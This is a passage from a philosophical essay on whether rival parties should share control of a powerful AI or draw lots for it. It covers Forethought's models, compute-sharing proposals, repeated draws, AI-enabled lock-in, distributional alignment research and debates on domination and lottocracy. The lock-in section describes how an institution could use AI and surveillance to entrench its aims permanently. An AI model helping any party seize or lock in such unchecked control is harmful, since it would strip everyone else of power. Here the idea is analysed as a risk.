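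This argument is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Aims of this kind are often ones that the winner can achieve only by restricting everyone else. Suppose each of the ten parties wants the whole world to live by its rules. Achieving this is worth 1, and having each party live by its own rules is worth 0. Living under another party's rules is worth −L. The draw is then worth

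0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × L

This is above zero only if L is less than 1/9. If losing is even an eighth as bad as winning is good, the parties would do better leaving one another alone. The argument therefore needs parties that care far more about ruling others than about being ruled. Claudia also has a complaint if Annie and Bob toss a coin for the whole world, since she lives in it too and may not want to worship either deity.

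### One controller or many

The number of controllers may also affect how well they use the AI. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million. In one of its models, a few powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who would put distant galaxies to the best possible use. Others are "rivals", who have incompatible plans for the same galaxies. The rest are "easygoers", who are content with the Milky Way and its neighbours. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of the distant resources, B/(R + B), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value with N powerholders is

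½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ)

In this model, a single powerholder chosen at random achieves 0.01 per cent of the possible value on average. Ten achieve 0.1 per cent and 10,000 achieve about 43 per cent, with a limit of 50 per cent. Ten people who share control can therefore expect to do ten times as well as one of them picked by lot.

The advantage comes from the easygoers, who leave the distant galaxies to anyone who wants them. If there were only bodhisattvas and rivals, in equal numbers, one random controller would achieve half the possible value on average, and so would any larger group. The draw and the split would tie again, and adding people would only make the result more predictable. The split does better when people want different things, because each can give up what matters less to them.

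Another of Forethought's models concerns goods that everyone values a little. A unit of spending is worth 1 to a party if it goes to that party's own project, and m if it goes to a common good. With N parties, paying for the common good together is worthwhile if N × m is at least 1. Suppose m is 0.2 for our ten parties, and nobody cares about anyone else's project. The winner of a draw would spend everything on its own project, so before the draw each party can expect 0.1. If the parties share control and all put their tenths into the common good, each gets 0.2.

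Powerholders may also think better about their values when their equals can contradict them. A lone ruler might hear only from yes-men. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come with the move from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

The main danger of adding powerholders is that one of them might destroy everything, if a single actor could. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would do so. On that guess, it finds that adding powerholders stops helping at about 10,000. All these figures are very uncertain. For instance, its estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random, so ten executives from one company would count as fewer than ten. The case against a single powerholder seems more reliable than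 any particular number.

Some people nevertheless defend concentrated control as the safer choice. If many people had AIs that could invent weapons and build better AIs, the most ruthless might strike first. Preventing this might require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would have all the power anyway. Defenders also argue that secure power could make a ruler kinder. They think past rulers caused so much suffering mainly because they feared rivals, wanted their subjects' wealth or relied on bad information. A loyal superintelligent AI could remove all these causes and let a ruler be generous while giving up almost nothing.

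The second argument is much weaker than the first. Leopold II ruled Belgians and Congolese at the same time, and the Congolese, who had less power to resist him, suffered far more. Defenders can reply that he wanted rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligent AI would not need to extort from anyone, but greed is only one motive for mistreating people. A ruler who wanted to convert everybody to one religion could do so without resistance, and could order the AI to stop raising objections.

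The danger from ruthless people with powerful AIs depends largely on whether one of them could cause a disaster alone. Suppose each of the ten parties independently has a 5 per cent chance of being malicious.

- If the parties draw lots for sole control, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent.
- If they share control and any one of them can cause a disaster, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.
- If they share control and a disaster would take at least six of them, it is about three in a million.

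Giving each party its own AI that can build weapons could therefore be much more dangerous than a draw, while requiring a majority for dangerous uses of a shared AI could be much safer.

Sharing also leaves room for threats, as Dai's scheme did. Forethought warns that if harms count for more than benefits, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. A sole controller would have no rivals to threaten it. But Forethought adds in the same essay that concentrating power makes it less likely that anyone with the right values will be able to trade.

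### Proposals for equal shares of AI

Politicians, companies and campaigners have proposed several ways to share AI more equally. The proposals here all divide computing power or income, and none uses a lottery.

Zhu (2023), in *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power*, warned that AI's growing need for computing power could make it centralised and exclusive. Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", in which everybody would get a share of the computing power of a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to TechSpot. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, wants Congress to pay for a monthly allowance of tokens, the snippets of text by which providers measure AI use, which every American could spend with any certified provider. Frazier thinks this is better than Altman's plan because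 Altman's would give a single company too much leverage.

Zuckerberg's manifesto promises free AI for billions of people, with an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk that others discuss. Frazier objects that an auction does not guarantee anybody anything. Tech Policy Press adds that the manifesto neglects the power that comes from owning computing hardware. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Billions of people could therefore use AI while a few companies decided how much they could use and on what terms.

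The most detailed plan for sharing income is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, which would give the American public half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), and plans to pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5 per cent dividend. That dividend would total $350 billion, roughly enough to pay about 340 million people that amount.

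Under the bill, people would get equal payments but would not direct the AI themselves. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in the companies. The public's shares would carry votes and board seats, which the government could use to block harmful decisions (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). Critics such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object that a government that owned a large stake in these companies would no longer be a neutral regulator. They also point out that Alaska and Norway built their public funds from resources they already owned, whereas Sanders would take shares from private companies.

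Altman has said he no longer believes in a universal basic income as much as he once did, and now favours collective ownership of computing power, company shares or something else. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that private schemes could make people dependent on companies, and argues for legislation and progressive taxes. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, though Tech Policy Press calls its mechanisms vague. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a national fund.

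A national fund does nothing for the girl in Azerbaijan, who bears the same risk as any American. *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, from the campaign group Equal Right, argues for a global fund instead. A global fund fits the Risk Compensation Principle much better, though it would need the cooperation of the few countries where the largest AI companies are based.

Most of these plans resemble the guaranteed floor more than an equal split of control. Frazier's token allowance would let each person direct a small part of what AI does, but only within rules that the providers and the government set. Another weakness of Altman's proposal is that people could resell their slices. If nine of the ten parties sold their computing power to the tenth, the buyer could end up with as much of it as the winner of a draw. The sellers would have agreed to this and received something in return,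 but anyone who thinks that people should always keep authority over their own lives has a reason to bar them from selling that part of the floor.

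## One draw for ever or a draw for every decision

Parties that cannot divide control at any one moment may still be able to take turns. The ten parties could hold a new draw for every major decision instead of drawing once for permanent control. Each party would still have one chance in ten in every draw, but over many draws control would come to be split roughly equally.

### What repetition does to the odds

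If the parties hold n draws, the binomial formula gives the probability that a particular party wins exactly k of them:

P(k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The fraction at the front counts the orders in which k wins and n − k losses can occur. A party's share of the wins averages 0.1 however many draws there are. Its standard deviation, which measures how far the share typically differs from that average, is √(0.1 × 0.9/n) = √(0.09/n). Setting k to zero gives the chance of never winning, 0.9ⁿ.

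The last two columns of the table use the two kinds of party from the previous section. A cautious party values a share x of control at √x, and an ambitious party needs at least half the control to achieve anything.

| Number of draws | Standard deviation of share | Chance of never winning | Value to a cautious party | Value to an ambitious party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
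| 10 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.03 | Under 0.003% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Equal split | 0 | 0% | 0.32 | 0 |

Ten draws already give the cautious party most of what it would gain from an equal split. The ambitious party does much worse than in a single draw, because it would have to win five times out of ten. On average, between three and four parties win nothing in ten draws, and the chance that each party wins exactly once is only 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04 per cent. After a hundred draws, the chance that any party has won nothing is below 0.03 per cent.

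These results depend on several conditions:

- The draws are independent. If one ticket settles ten decisions in a row, a hundred decisions contain only ten draws.
- The decisions are of similar importance.
- Later winners can undo earlier decisions. Suppose again that each party independently has a 5 per cent chance of being malicious. A hundred draws give almost every party a turn, so the chance that a malicious one gets a turn is about 40 per cent, against 5 per cent in a single draw. That is much worse if one turn is enough to do permanent harm.
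- No winner can cancel the remaining draws.

Being able to undo decisions also has a drawback, since each winner may dismantle what the last one built. A project that needs particular winners in three consecutive draws has one chance in a thousand of getting them. Longer turns would help, but they would also mean fewer draws.

### One decision that outweighs the rest

Suppose that 99 of the hundred decisions are worth 1 each and the other, perhaps who designs the AI's successor, is worth 891. That decision makes up nine tenths of the total, and each party has a 90 per cent chance of losing it. A party that loses it can expect a tenth of the other 99 decisions, or 1 per cent of the total, while the winner can expect 91 per cent. A single draw that guaranteed every party at least 1 per cent would give the same shares, except that here the loser's 1 per cent is only an average.

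More generally, if decision i has importance wᵢ, a party's share varies as much as it would over this number of equal draws:

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

For a hundred equal decisions the formula gives 100, but in the example it gives 990²/(99 + 891²), or about 1.2. Even if the largest decision made up only half the total, the hundred draws would be equivalent to about four draws for equal decisions.

The parties could settle the most important decision by negotiation or a vote instead of drawing lots for it. But they would have to recognise it beforehand, and a decision's importance may become clear only years later.

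### A winner who ends the series

Whoever wins an early draw might be able to make it the last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how this could happen in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). On their definition, a feature of the world becomes *locked in* at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. They argue that AGI would make it possible to lock in the aims of a dominant institution:

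1. The institution records its aims in AI systems that can judge new situations, or in digital copies of human minds. Error correction and copies in many places prevent the record from decaying.
2. It replaces human officials, who have desires of their own, with AI systems. To stop the systems' aims from drifting, it can regularly reset them to a tested state, or consult many of them and follow the majority.
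3. It uses its economic and military superiority to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or leaving to settle space.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years, though they argue only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They suspect that, given enough time and effort, people could learn to make AI reliably pursue the aims they give it, but they leave open whether this will happen. They also allow that the necessary technology might arrive some time after AGI.

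A party that won the right to make only one decision would not have this kind of dominance, but a party that won full control would be much closer to it, even if its turn was supposed to last a month, because it could overrule everyone else. Repeated draws for full control could therefore be more dangerous than a single draw. Suppose nine parties would hand over the AI on time and one would keep it for ever. In a single draw for permanent control, the untrustworthy party has a 10 per cent chance of winning. In a series, it needs to win only once, so its chance is 65 per cent over ten draws and more than 99.99 per cent over a hundred. If the parties want a series, they should draw for limited decisions and make sure that no winner can change the schedule.

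The same technology could protect the schedule of draws. Forethought's list of aims that could be preserved includes making sure that future decisions are democratic. An institution could also remain open to change only through certain people's decisions. The parties could likewise lock in the rule that draws continue while leaving the decisions themselves open. They would probably want a way to end the series by common consent, in case it worked badly.

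### Does a past loss earn a better chance?

If the series does continue, a party may lose nine draws and ask for better odds in the tenth. Its case depends partly on whether the parties are drawing for the same good or a new one. The mother with one ticket to Disney World was right to refuse Benjamin a second toss for it. But if she got another ticket a year later, most people would probably think Benjamin should have it, since Abigail has already been.

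Broome's theory can support this. The first draw gave both children an equal chance, and so the same surrogate satisfaction, but Abigail also got the trip. It is harder to decide between Benjamin and a third child, Clara, who was not in the first draw. Neither has been to Disney World, but Benjamin has had a chance to go. Lazenby's position favours Clara, because he counts entering a claim in a lottery as a kind of satisfaction, so Benjamin's earlier chance weighs against him. On Vong's view, the first toss satisfied Benjamin's claim to a fair procedure but left his claim to the trip intact, which seems to put him on equal terms with Clara.

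I think Vong's view is more plausible here. If Benjamin's unsuccessful chance counted against him, a child could have worse odds next year just because they lost this year. Lazenby's view is more appealing when chances are all that anyone can hand out, because giving the same person chance after chance looks like favouritism even if that person always loses.

The disagreement is sharper when there is still only one good and nobody has received it yet, as in the buoy case. Sailor B beats sailor A in a draw, and then C and D fall overboard before the captain throws the buoy. The table shows the chances each view gives the sailors in the second draw.

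| View | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broome's original view, as Vong interprets it | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Vong | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Le Blevennec | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

On Broome's original view, A has used up his claim. Vong lets A enter a new draw and ignores B's win. Broome objected that this is unfair to B, who could win draw after draw and then drown because he lost the last one.

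Vong replied with an example in which the only buoy is defective. It will still save a sailor, but the rescue will be more stressful. B wins it in a draw against A. The captain then finds a normal buoy, throws it to B, and throws the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain that he did not get the buoy he had won. Vong concludes that B only ever had a claim to being saved, not to that particular buoy, and that winning an earlier draw gives nobody a special claim in a later one.

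Le Blevennec answers that B may have grounds for complaint but no reason to complain, because he got something better. She reverses the example so that B wins the normal buoy but the captain throws it to A and gives B the defective one. B survives, but he could reasonably ask why A got the buoy he had won. She accepts that, to be consistent, she must also say B would have a claim to a red buoy he had won if the captain gave him an identical blue one, although she does not think the captain would owe him compensation. Her reversed example seems to show that winning a fair draw counts for something.

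Le Blevennec therefore prefers the rule that a winner keeps the chances of everyone already defeated. If a fifth sailor, E, falls in after B's second win, B has a four-fifths chance against E in the third draw. B's overall chance is then ½ × ½ × ⅘ = ⅕, the same as everyone else's. If an eleventh party arrived after ten had drawn lots for the AI, the winner would have ten chances in eleven against it. Each of the original ten would then have had an overall chance of 1/10 × 10/11 = 1/11, the same as the newcomer's. Le Blevennec adds that a draw with only one entrant does not count. A party therefore could not gain an advantage by declaring itself the winner before the others arrived.

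Carrying chances forward protects winners, but it doesn't help A. When there are many separate decisions, the parties can help losers without changing anyone's initial chances by having each winner sit out until all ten parties have won once. At the outset, each party still has a 1/10 chance of winning the first decision, a 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10 chance of winning the second, and a 1/10 chance of winning each later one, but its chance of winning nothing in ten draws falls from 35 per cent to zero. This seems better than independent draws whatever a used chance is worth, as long as the decisions are about equally important. If they are not, a party might win a trivial decision and have to sit out a vital one. Whoever sets the agenda could also save trivial decisions for the end of a round if a rival had yet to win.

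### Decisions that arrive one at a time

The parties may not know which decisions lie ahead. Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, study a version of this problem. Goods arrive one by one, and a rule must immediately and permanently give each to one of n people, who may value the goods differently. The rule can use their valuations of the goods that have arrived so far, but it has no information about future goods, including how many there will be.

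Giving everything to one person at random would again be fair ex ante. To measure fairness ex post, Chen and Long add the value of person i's goods, Uᵢ, to the value of the best single good that i missed, bᵢ. They compare the total with an equal share of Vᵢ, the value that i places on all the goods together:

Uᵢ + bᵢ ≥ α × Vᵢ/n

A higher α is a stronger guarantee. Earlier researchers had proved that no rule without randomness can guarantee any α above zero for every possible sequence of goods. Chen and Long prove that a lottery cannot do so either if the guarantee must hold however the draws turn out. The argument is short:

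1. Suppose a random rule meets some guarantee in every outcome it could produce.
2. Replace each draw with a fixed choice. Give the good to the lowest-numbered person who had any chance of winning it.
3. The result is one that the random rule could have produced, so it also meets the guarantee.
4. The new rule involves no chance, so a rule without randomness can meet the same guarantee.

Randomness can still make bad outcomes rare. If each good goes to a person drawn independently at random, the average α in the worst case shrinks as the group grows, to about 1/ln n for large n. Chen and Long's algorithm also gives everyone a 1/n chance of each good, but it coordinates the draws. It keeps a separate count of goods for each person and each range of values, and the person receives exactly one of every k goods in that count. For large groups, it achieves an α of at least about 0.38 with probability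 close to 1. This resembles making winners sit out, but it also works when goods differ in value.

We cannot infer from the result for large groups how well the algorithm would work for ten parties. Envy-freeness up to one good, the standard used earlier for a fixed set of goods, is harder to achieve: with n parties, no rule can guarantee even a rough approximation to it with a probability above (n + 1)/(2n), which is 55 per cent for ten parties. Chen and Long also assume that the sequence of goods does not depend on who wins the draws. Parties directing an AI would break this assumption if winning one decision let them choose what came up next.

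### Language models that answer in proportion

Some researchers are training language models to give each answer as often as people in a population would give it. This amounts to a small draw each time the model responds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this aim *distributional pluralism* and contrasts it with *Overton pluralism*, which means representing a range of views that people support. Suppose 90 per cent of people favour a policy and 10 per cent oppose it. A distributional model would support the policy in about nine answers out of ten, while an Overton model could explain both views every time, which is more like a split than a draw.

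Ordinary questions to a chatbot meet the conditions for repeated draws fairly well. The stakes are mostly low, people can ignore a bad answer, and getting one answer doesn't prevent them from asking again. If a million people asked about the policy, between 9.9 and 10.1 per cent of the answers would almost certainly oppose it. But each person who asked once would see only one view, and might not realise that the model could have given another. Someone using the model for a single momentous decision would also get only one draw.

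The standard way to train a model on human preferences does not produce proportional answers. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a score to each answer, and the model learns to produce answers with high scores. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of the people prefer one of two answers, a model trained with the pure form of this method always gives that answer.

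Random dictatorship would be exactly proportional, but Kim and colleagues prove that no method can learn it from pairwise comparisons alone. To see why, suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. People in both populations split evenly over every pair, but A is the first choice of half the first population and of nobody in the second.

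Their method instead finds the largest share of people who could rank each answer first, given the comparisons, and makes the answer's probability proportional to that share. With only two answers, the probabilities exactly match the shares of people who prefer each one. In the three-answer example, each answer gets a one-third chance, including the one that nobody ranks first.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured proportionality by dividing each film's chance of recommendation by the share of people who ranked it first, and taking the lowest ratio. The most proportional version of their method scored 0.49, while standard training scored 0. But people preferred the film it recommended to a randomly chosen one only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under standard training. When Kim and colleagues trained a small language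 model to answer questions about favourite colours, their method scored 0.09 and standard training again scored 0. A score of 0.09 means that at least one group got less than a tenth of its proportional share.

A model also has to be able to carry out the draw. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. It chose the first option in all 200 trials, though it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of trials. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches models to follow instructions, seems largely responsible, since instruction-tuned models did worse on average than their original versions in all three families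 that Jang and colleagues compared. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also reports that instruction-tuned models from two families had less accurate probabilities than their original versions in all ten comparisons. A different kind of training gave the best results in nine of fifteen comparisons.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, reduced the problem by having a model answer the same question many times and rewarding answers that came up too rarely. For a coin with a 0.5 per cent chance of heads, a small model gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent before training and 4.1 per cent afterwards, still about eight times the correct figure. The improvement carried over to kinds of distribution not seen in training, and to survey opinions when the prompt stated the percentages.

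Developers also need to know what the percentages are. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on the American public's answers to Pew Research Center surveys. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Training on one topic usually improved the model's answers on others, but also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. After Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the model cut off about a third of its stories and told jokes without punchlines. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a population's opinions without training on survey results, which might avoid such side effects.

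These experiments mostly used small or older models, and newer ones may be better at drawing at random. Still, a party with a 30 per cent share would have had no chance of winning a 70:30 draw held by GPT-4o, even though the model described the odds correctly. The parties could avoid this by using the AI only to work out the odds and holding the draw with a separate random-number generator that they could all inspect.

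## A single controller chosen by lot: the objections from political equality and domination

A random-number generator that everyone can inspect helps prevent a rigged draw, but it does not limit what the winner does afterwards. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) describes a rough precedent from ancient Persia. Darius and his rivals agreed that the empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first when they met at an appointed place. Darius cheated by having his horse put with a mare there beforehand.

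If Darius had played fair, each rival would have had the same chance of the throne, but all except the winner would still have become subjects of an absolute ruler. In Herodotus's account, a nobleman called Otanes refused to take part for this reason. He had argued for popular rule, and when the others chose monarchy, he said he wanted neither to rule nor to be ruled and withdrew on condition that none of them would ever rule over him or his descendants.

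### Equality after the draw

*Relational egalitarians* think that equality depends more on how people stand to one another than on how much each of them has. A peasant may eat well and still have to step aside for a lord. The political philosophers Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff have used this idea to explain why people should have equal political power. *Power and Equality* (Viehoff 2019) describes Kolodny's test, under which a society is presumptively unequal if some people have more power than others and are not firmly disposed to refrain from using it, as something they owe the others. Kolodny worries less about power that people can escape, such as an employer's, or power that someone exercises as the agent of the people subject to it.

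Applied to the draw, the argument runs as follows:

1. People stand as equals only if none of them has far more power over the rest than the rest have in return, unless the rest can leave or the powerful person acts as their agent.
2. The winner of the draw can overrule everyone, nobody can move out of the AI's reach, and the winner acts on their own behalf.
3. An equal chance of winning, before the draw, gives the losers no power over the winner after it.
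4. So the losers are the winner's inferiors, however fair the draw was.

Viehoff makes a point about voting that is close to the third premise. Suppose you must register in January to vote in June. In January you have a chance to acquire power over the result, but you do not yet have that power, and if you fail to register you never will. Viehoff leaves open whether someone who failed to register can complain. The losers of a draw seem to have a stronger complaint, since they could have done nothing to get a different ticket.

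Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, also compares citizens to spouses. In a marriage of equals, both partners need roughly equal power over their common life, even if one would usually make better decisions. They can take turns, divide up areas of life or toss coins, because they need this power over the relationship as it goes on, not over each choice. But suppose they toss a single coin on their wedding day, and the winner decides from then on where they live, how they spend their money and how they raise their children. Although both had the same chance, the marriage is as unequal as one in which the husband decides everything because he is the husband.

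But Viehoff also gives the best reasons to doubt the first premise. A doctor on call may park where others cannot and make other drivers pull over, as a lord in his carriage once could. Nobody need regard the doctor as a superior, because her privileges serve everyone's interests alike, whereas the lord had his because people thought that lords mattered more. Viehoff also imagines a nomadic tribe without ranks, in which one member happens to meet someone from a rival tribe. She negotiates hunting rules that will bind everybody for years, since another opportunity may not come soon. She has far more power than anyone else in the tribe, but she does not become their social superior.

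On this view, unequal power makes people inferior only if society's reason for it is that some people matter more than others. A fair draw does not make the losers inferior by this standard, because chance, not anyone's importance, decides who gets control. Viehoff concludes that objections to caste do not establish a right to equal power. The ideal of friendship (or marriage) does, but only for people who are in some way committed to such a relationship. Fellow citizens may have that commitment, but ten rival parties, some of which would gladly suppress the others, may not. If they don't, the comparison with marriage is much weaker.

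Still, the doctor's privilege ends once she has parked, and Viehoff would not expect her to look down on him if they met in a bar that evening. The controller of a sufficiently powerful AI, by contrast, would have power over every part of other people's lives. Anyone who depended on the controller's goodwill for housing, work and medicine would have good reason to flatter and defer to them. A draw could therefore lead to something like a caste system, even if nobody thought at the start that the winner mattered more.

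### Unchecked power

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) have an objection that does not depend on any bond between the people involved. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but he could, so the slave lives as he pleases only because the master allows it. This is domination because nothing checks the master's power. How he got that power makes no difference, so if ten people drew lots to decide which of them would own the other nine, the nine would still be slaves.

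Pettit has also proposed a test for democratic government: when the state decides against you, you should be able to think of it as tough luck, and not as the work of someone else's will. If a city needs a prison, everyone has an equal say in where it goes, and it ends up in your district, that is tough luck. Losing a draw for control of the AI is tough luck too, but the draw happens only once. If the winner then decides to put a prison next to your house, you can't think of that as tough luck, because it is the work of the winner's will.

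Kolodny, in *Replies*, calls the republican worry about domination an "unstable amalgam". He thinks it mixes a wish to be safe from invasion with an objection to being someone's inferior. A controller who was unable to harm anyone might still decide everything else, so the others could be safe from invasion and still be the controller's inferiors.

Philosophers also disagree about whether domination requires one side to have more power than the other. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, argues that it does. This affects how we compare a sole controller with ten parties that each have an AI capable of devastating the rest. Each of the ten would have unchecked power to harm the others, but on MacRae's view none would dominate, because their power would be equal. They might all be safer if one of them had sole control, but that party would then dominate the other nine.

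### Why not toss a coin for every law?

A defender of the draw could answer that people value democracy because it is fair, and that a draw is as fair as any vote. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) objects that this reasoning would also justify flipping a coin wherever a state would otherwise hold a vote. A coin flip would save the expense of campaigns and debates, and it would treat everyone equally because nobody could influence the result. Hardly anyone would accept this. Estlund infers that the authority of democratic laws rests partly on something other than fairness. He suggests that we want governments to consult people's opinions because we expect this to produce at least somewhat better decisions than a coin flip.

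Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, calls a coin toss "the epitome of fairness" for choosing between two alternatives. But he adds that we would not think it fair to distribute a good by giving all of it to the winner of a toss. The objection to option (b) for the ten parties is much the same. His own theory requires that a procedure for making laws be fair, and also that people be able to defend it as the best available at finding right answers, on grounds every reasonable citizen could accept.

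Drawing one person to decide is better than flipping a coin by this standard, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer and each of 101 people independently has the same chance of finding it.

| Procedure | Chance of a right answer if each person has 60% | Chance of a right answer if each person has 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Let one person, drawn at random, decide | 60% | 40% |
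| Hold a majority vote | About 98% | About 2% |

This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. Real people read the same news and often make the same mistakes, so the advantage of voting is smaller than the table suggests. The last column shows the danger of voting on questions that most people get wrong. Access to the AI's advice doesn't favor a sole controller, because the AI could advise 101 people just as well.

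Viehoff accepts the conclusion that Estlund finds absurd, that people could have a duty to obey a coin. He thinks the point of obeying a democratic law is to let people who disagree settle on common rules without the stronger side dictating them, and a coin can achieve this too. We may prefer voting because it leads to better decisions or because deliberating together is valuable, but these are separate reasons.

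This reply does not support a draw for control, because choosing a lawgiver by lot, unlike choosing a law by coin flip, puts everyone else under the winner's authority. Viehoff also thinks that even an egalitarian procedure loses its special authority when people use their power only for their own benefit. Each of the ten parties wants control to pursue aims that the others do not share, so on Viehoff's account the winner's orders would probably lack authority even if the draw itself had some.

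### Random ballots

If the problem with tossing a coin is that it ignores what people think, drawing one ballot at random may do better. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls this *lottery voting*. He takes the name from the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar, who proposed the method in 1984 for electing representatives, and suggests that groups could also use it to make decisions directly. He argues that it is democratic, since the result depends on what people want, and egalitarian, since each voter has an equal chance of casting the decisive ballot. Majority rule can exclude a permanent minority from influence. In twenty separate decisions, a bloc with a tenth of the votes would win none under majority rule and an average of two under lottery voting.

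Saunders defines political equality as an equal "(chance of) influence" for everyone, and most of the disagreement is about whether a chance is enough. Viehoff holds that a chance of acquiring power is not yet power. This may not matter much in lottery voting, because everyone votes before the draw. The voter whose ballot is drawn is in a similar position to someone who turns out to have cast the deciding vote in a close election. Nobody has to obey that voter, and there was no point in flattering or threatening them in particular, because nobody knew who it would be.

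Estlund considers another method with the same odds, which he calls Queen for a Day, in which a citizen picked at random decides. Under this method, there is a period when one person knowingly holds the power to decide, and everybody else can bribe, beg or threaten that person. A draw for control of the AI is like Queen for a Day, except that the winner's control does not end.

The parties could copy lottery voting more closely by each writing complete instructions for the AI. After the draw, the AI would follow the winning set and take no further orders from anyone. Nobody would be in charge, provided the rules banned instructions such as "obey me". But the nine losers would live permanently under a plan that only the winner wanted. Nobody could change it if it worked out badly, whereas in lottery voting a later ballot can reverse an earlier one.

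### Legislatures chosen by lot

Some political philosophers want lawmakers to be chosen by lot, but the bodies they propose are very different from a single controller. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, describes a system that Alexander Guerrero proposed in 2014 and called *lottocracy*. Each subject, such as agriculture or tax, would have its own legislature of about 300 people drawn by lot. Members would serve for three years, with a hundred leaving every year. They would meet several times a year, be well paid and call experts to advise them.

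Guerrero's main concern is *capture*, in which rich interests gain control of politicians. It can be worth paying for influence over a politician who may vote on every subject for decades. A member of one of these legislatures is a much worse investment. If there were twenty of them, buying a majority in each would take 151 × 20 = 3,020 people, and the buyer would have to start again within three years. The same reasoning counts strongly against a draw for sole control of the AI, because whoever could bribe, blackmail or deceive the one permanent controller would gain influence over everything at once.

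Chance plays a smaller role in Claudio López-Guerra's *enfranchisement lottery*, in which a random sample of citizens would learn about the candidates and then elect representatives on everyone's behalf. According to Slater, López-Guerra considers universal suffrage better than the version of the lottery he discusses.

| Scheme | Who holds power | For how long | Over what | Who can reverse the result |
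|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery voting | One voter, who does not know it when voting | One decision | One question | Later voters |
| Enfranchisement lottery | A large sample of citizens | One election | The choice of representatives | The next sample |
| Lottocracy | About 300 people in each legislature | Three years | One subject | Later members |
| Draw for sole control of the AI | One party | Permanently | Everything | Nobody |

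The defence of each of the first three schemes depends on the features listed in its row. A sample of 300 will resemble the public fairly closely, which a sample of one cannot do. If 30 per cent of people hold some opinion, about three quarters of samples of 300 will contain between 27 and 33 per cent who share it. Short terms mean a bad choice does not last. Narrow powers mean a member of the tax legislature has to obey other people's laws on everything else. Without these features, the only defence left is that everyone had an equal chance of selection.

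Critics doubt that chance is enough even with all these features. Slater reports Lachlan Umbers's argument that rich interests would turn to the experts and lobbyists who inform the members, and that inexperienced members might be easier to mislead. Cristina Lafont objects that lottocracy is rule by a minority, even if the minority resembles everyone else. The numbers support her objection. Twenty legislatures would take in 2,000 new members a year, or 100,000 in fifty years, so in a country with 250 million adults only about one person in 2,500 would ever serve. Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, who have written a book against lottocracy together, argue that the rest would have to defer to decisions they had no part in, made by people they could not vote out. Viehoff makes the same complaint about chances of power, and it must be much stronger against one permanent controller.

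Slater's own objection is about authorisation, and he explains it with an imaginary AI called Landru, which studies everyone's opinions and produces better laws than any politician. If all that mattered was good laws that match public opinion, Slater argues, Landru should replace Guerrero's legislatures as well as parliament. Slater thinks this would be missing something, because the public would not have authorised the laws. Likewise, an assistant who arranges a meeting without asking can wrong an employer who would have requested it. A public vote on Landru's proposals would solve the problem, as long as Landru could explain them well enough for people to know what they were approving. In a lottery for control, even losers who had agreed to the draw would have approved only the choice of a controller, which is not obviously the same as approving what the controller does.

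### Rights, removal and a larger assembly

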